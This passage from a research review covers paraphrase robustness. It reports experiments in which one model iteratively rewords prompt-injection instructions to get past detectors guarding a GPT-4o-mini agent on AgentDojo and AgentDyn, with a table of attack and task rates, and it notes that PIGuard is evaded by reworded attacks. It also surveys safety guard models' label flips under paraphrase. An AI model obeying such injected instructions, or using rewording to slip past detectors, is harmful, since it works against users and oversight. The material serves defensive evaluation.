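The test used a much stronger attack, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reworded each instruction over six rounds and received the result after each one. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal. A rewrite that lost the instruction's meaning would normally fail, so the test automatically checks validity, which sentiment experiments do not. The table shows results on two benchmarks for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. "Tasks" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

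| α | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rewrites) | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.6% | 36.7% |
| 0.001 | 8.1% | 58.8% | 10.4% | 27.8% |
| 0.005 | 6.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% | 26.7% |
| 0.01 | 3.8% | 50.5% | 6.5% | 26.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 41.7% | 1.6% | 3.3% |

On AgentDojo, a weight of 0.01 halved the success rate of attacks and lowered the task completion rate by seven points. Higher weights stopped nearly all attacks but made the agent much less useful, presumably because the detector removed too many harmless sentences. On AgentDyn, which has longer and more complex tasks, an agent protected at α = 0.05 could do almost nothing.

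The share of tasks completed on AgentDyn fell from 36.7% to 27.8%, which is too large a drop to be caused by rewrites with a weight of one in a thousand. The first figure seems to come from a single trained detector, while the second is an average of three. Moving the detection threshold in either direction also lowered the first figure, to 18% or 23%, although a threshold that removes fewer sentences should help the agent. The 36.7% is therefore probably high by chance, and light retraining probably reduces task completion by less than the two figures suggest.

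Liu and colleagues compared the rewrites with a method that takes less computation because it shifts the embeddings of malicious sentences without generating any text. At α = 0.01, this method allowed 4.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 49.4% of tasks, almost the same as the rewrites. The rewrites tended to preserve slightly more of the agent's usefulness. All the paraphrase experiments used the same collection of rewrites, so they don't show whether seven styles work better than one.

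In the experiment, PIGuard, an existing detector, stopped every attack on AgentDojo that used the benchmark's fixed wording, but 26.7% of attacks succeeded when Gemini could revise the wording.

### Language models that have to classify paraphrases

Other studies test how consistently models respond to ordinary rewording, without searching for the most damaging paraphrase. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier work in which older classifiers changed 15% to 17% of their predictions on inference tasks after automatic paraphrasing. Transformers changed fewer, but nobody had verified that the paraphrases kept their meaning. For newer models, *RoParQ* (2025) reports that consistency on paraphrased multiple-choice questions usually increases with model size, though gaps remain. Sentence structure may still matter, since *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026)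 mentions research in which deeper syntactic paraphrases were particularly difficult.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a correlation of −0.51 between consistency and accuracy among models with up to 15 billion parameters, so the models that changed their answers least tended to be wrong more often. In larger models, consistency was a better sign of robustness.

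*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies the idea to guard models, which classify whether a chatbot's response is safe. One language model paraphrases each response, and another, acting as a judge, removes paraphrases that change the meaning. The "label flip rate" is the share of responses for which at least one remaining paraphrase gets a different safety label from the original. Unlike an attack success rate, it also counts cases in which the guard model misclassified the original but classified the paraphrase correctly. The paper proposes training the guard model to give all paraphrases of a response the same label. This requires no human labels, but it could also teach the model to make the same mistake on every paraphrase.
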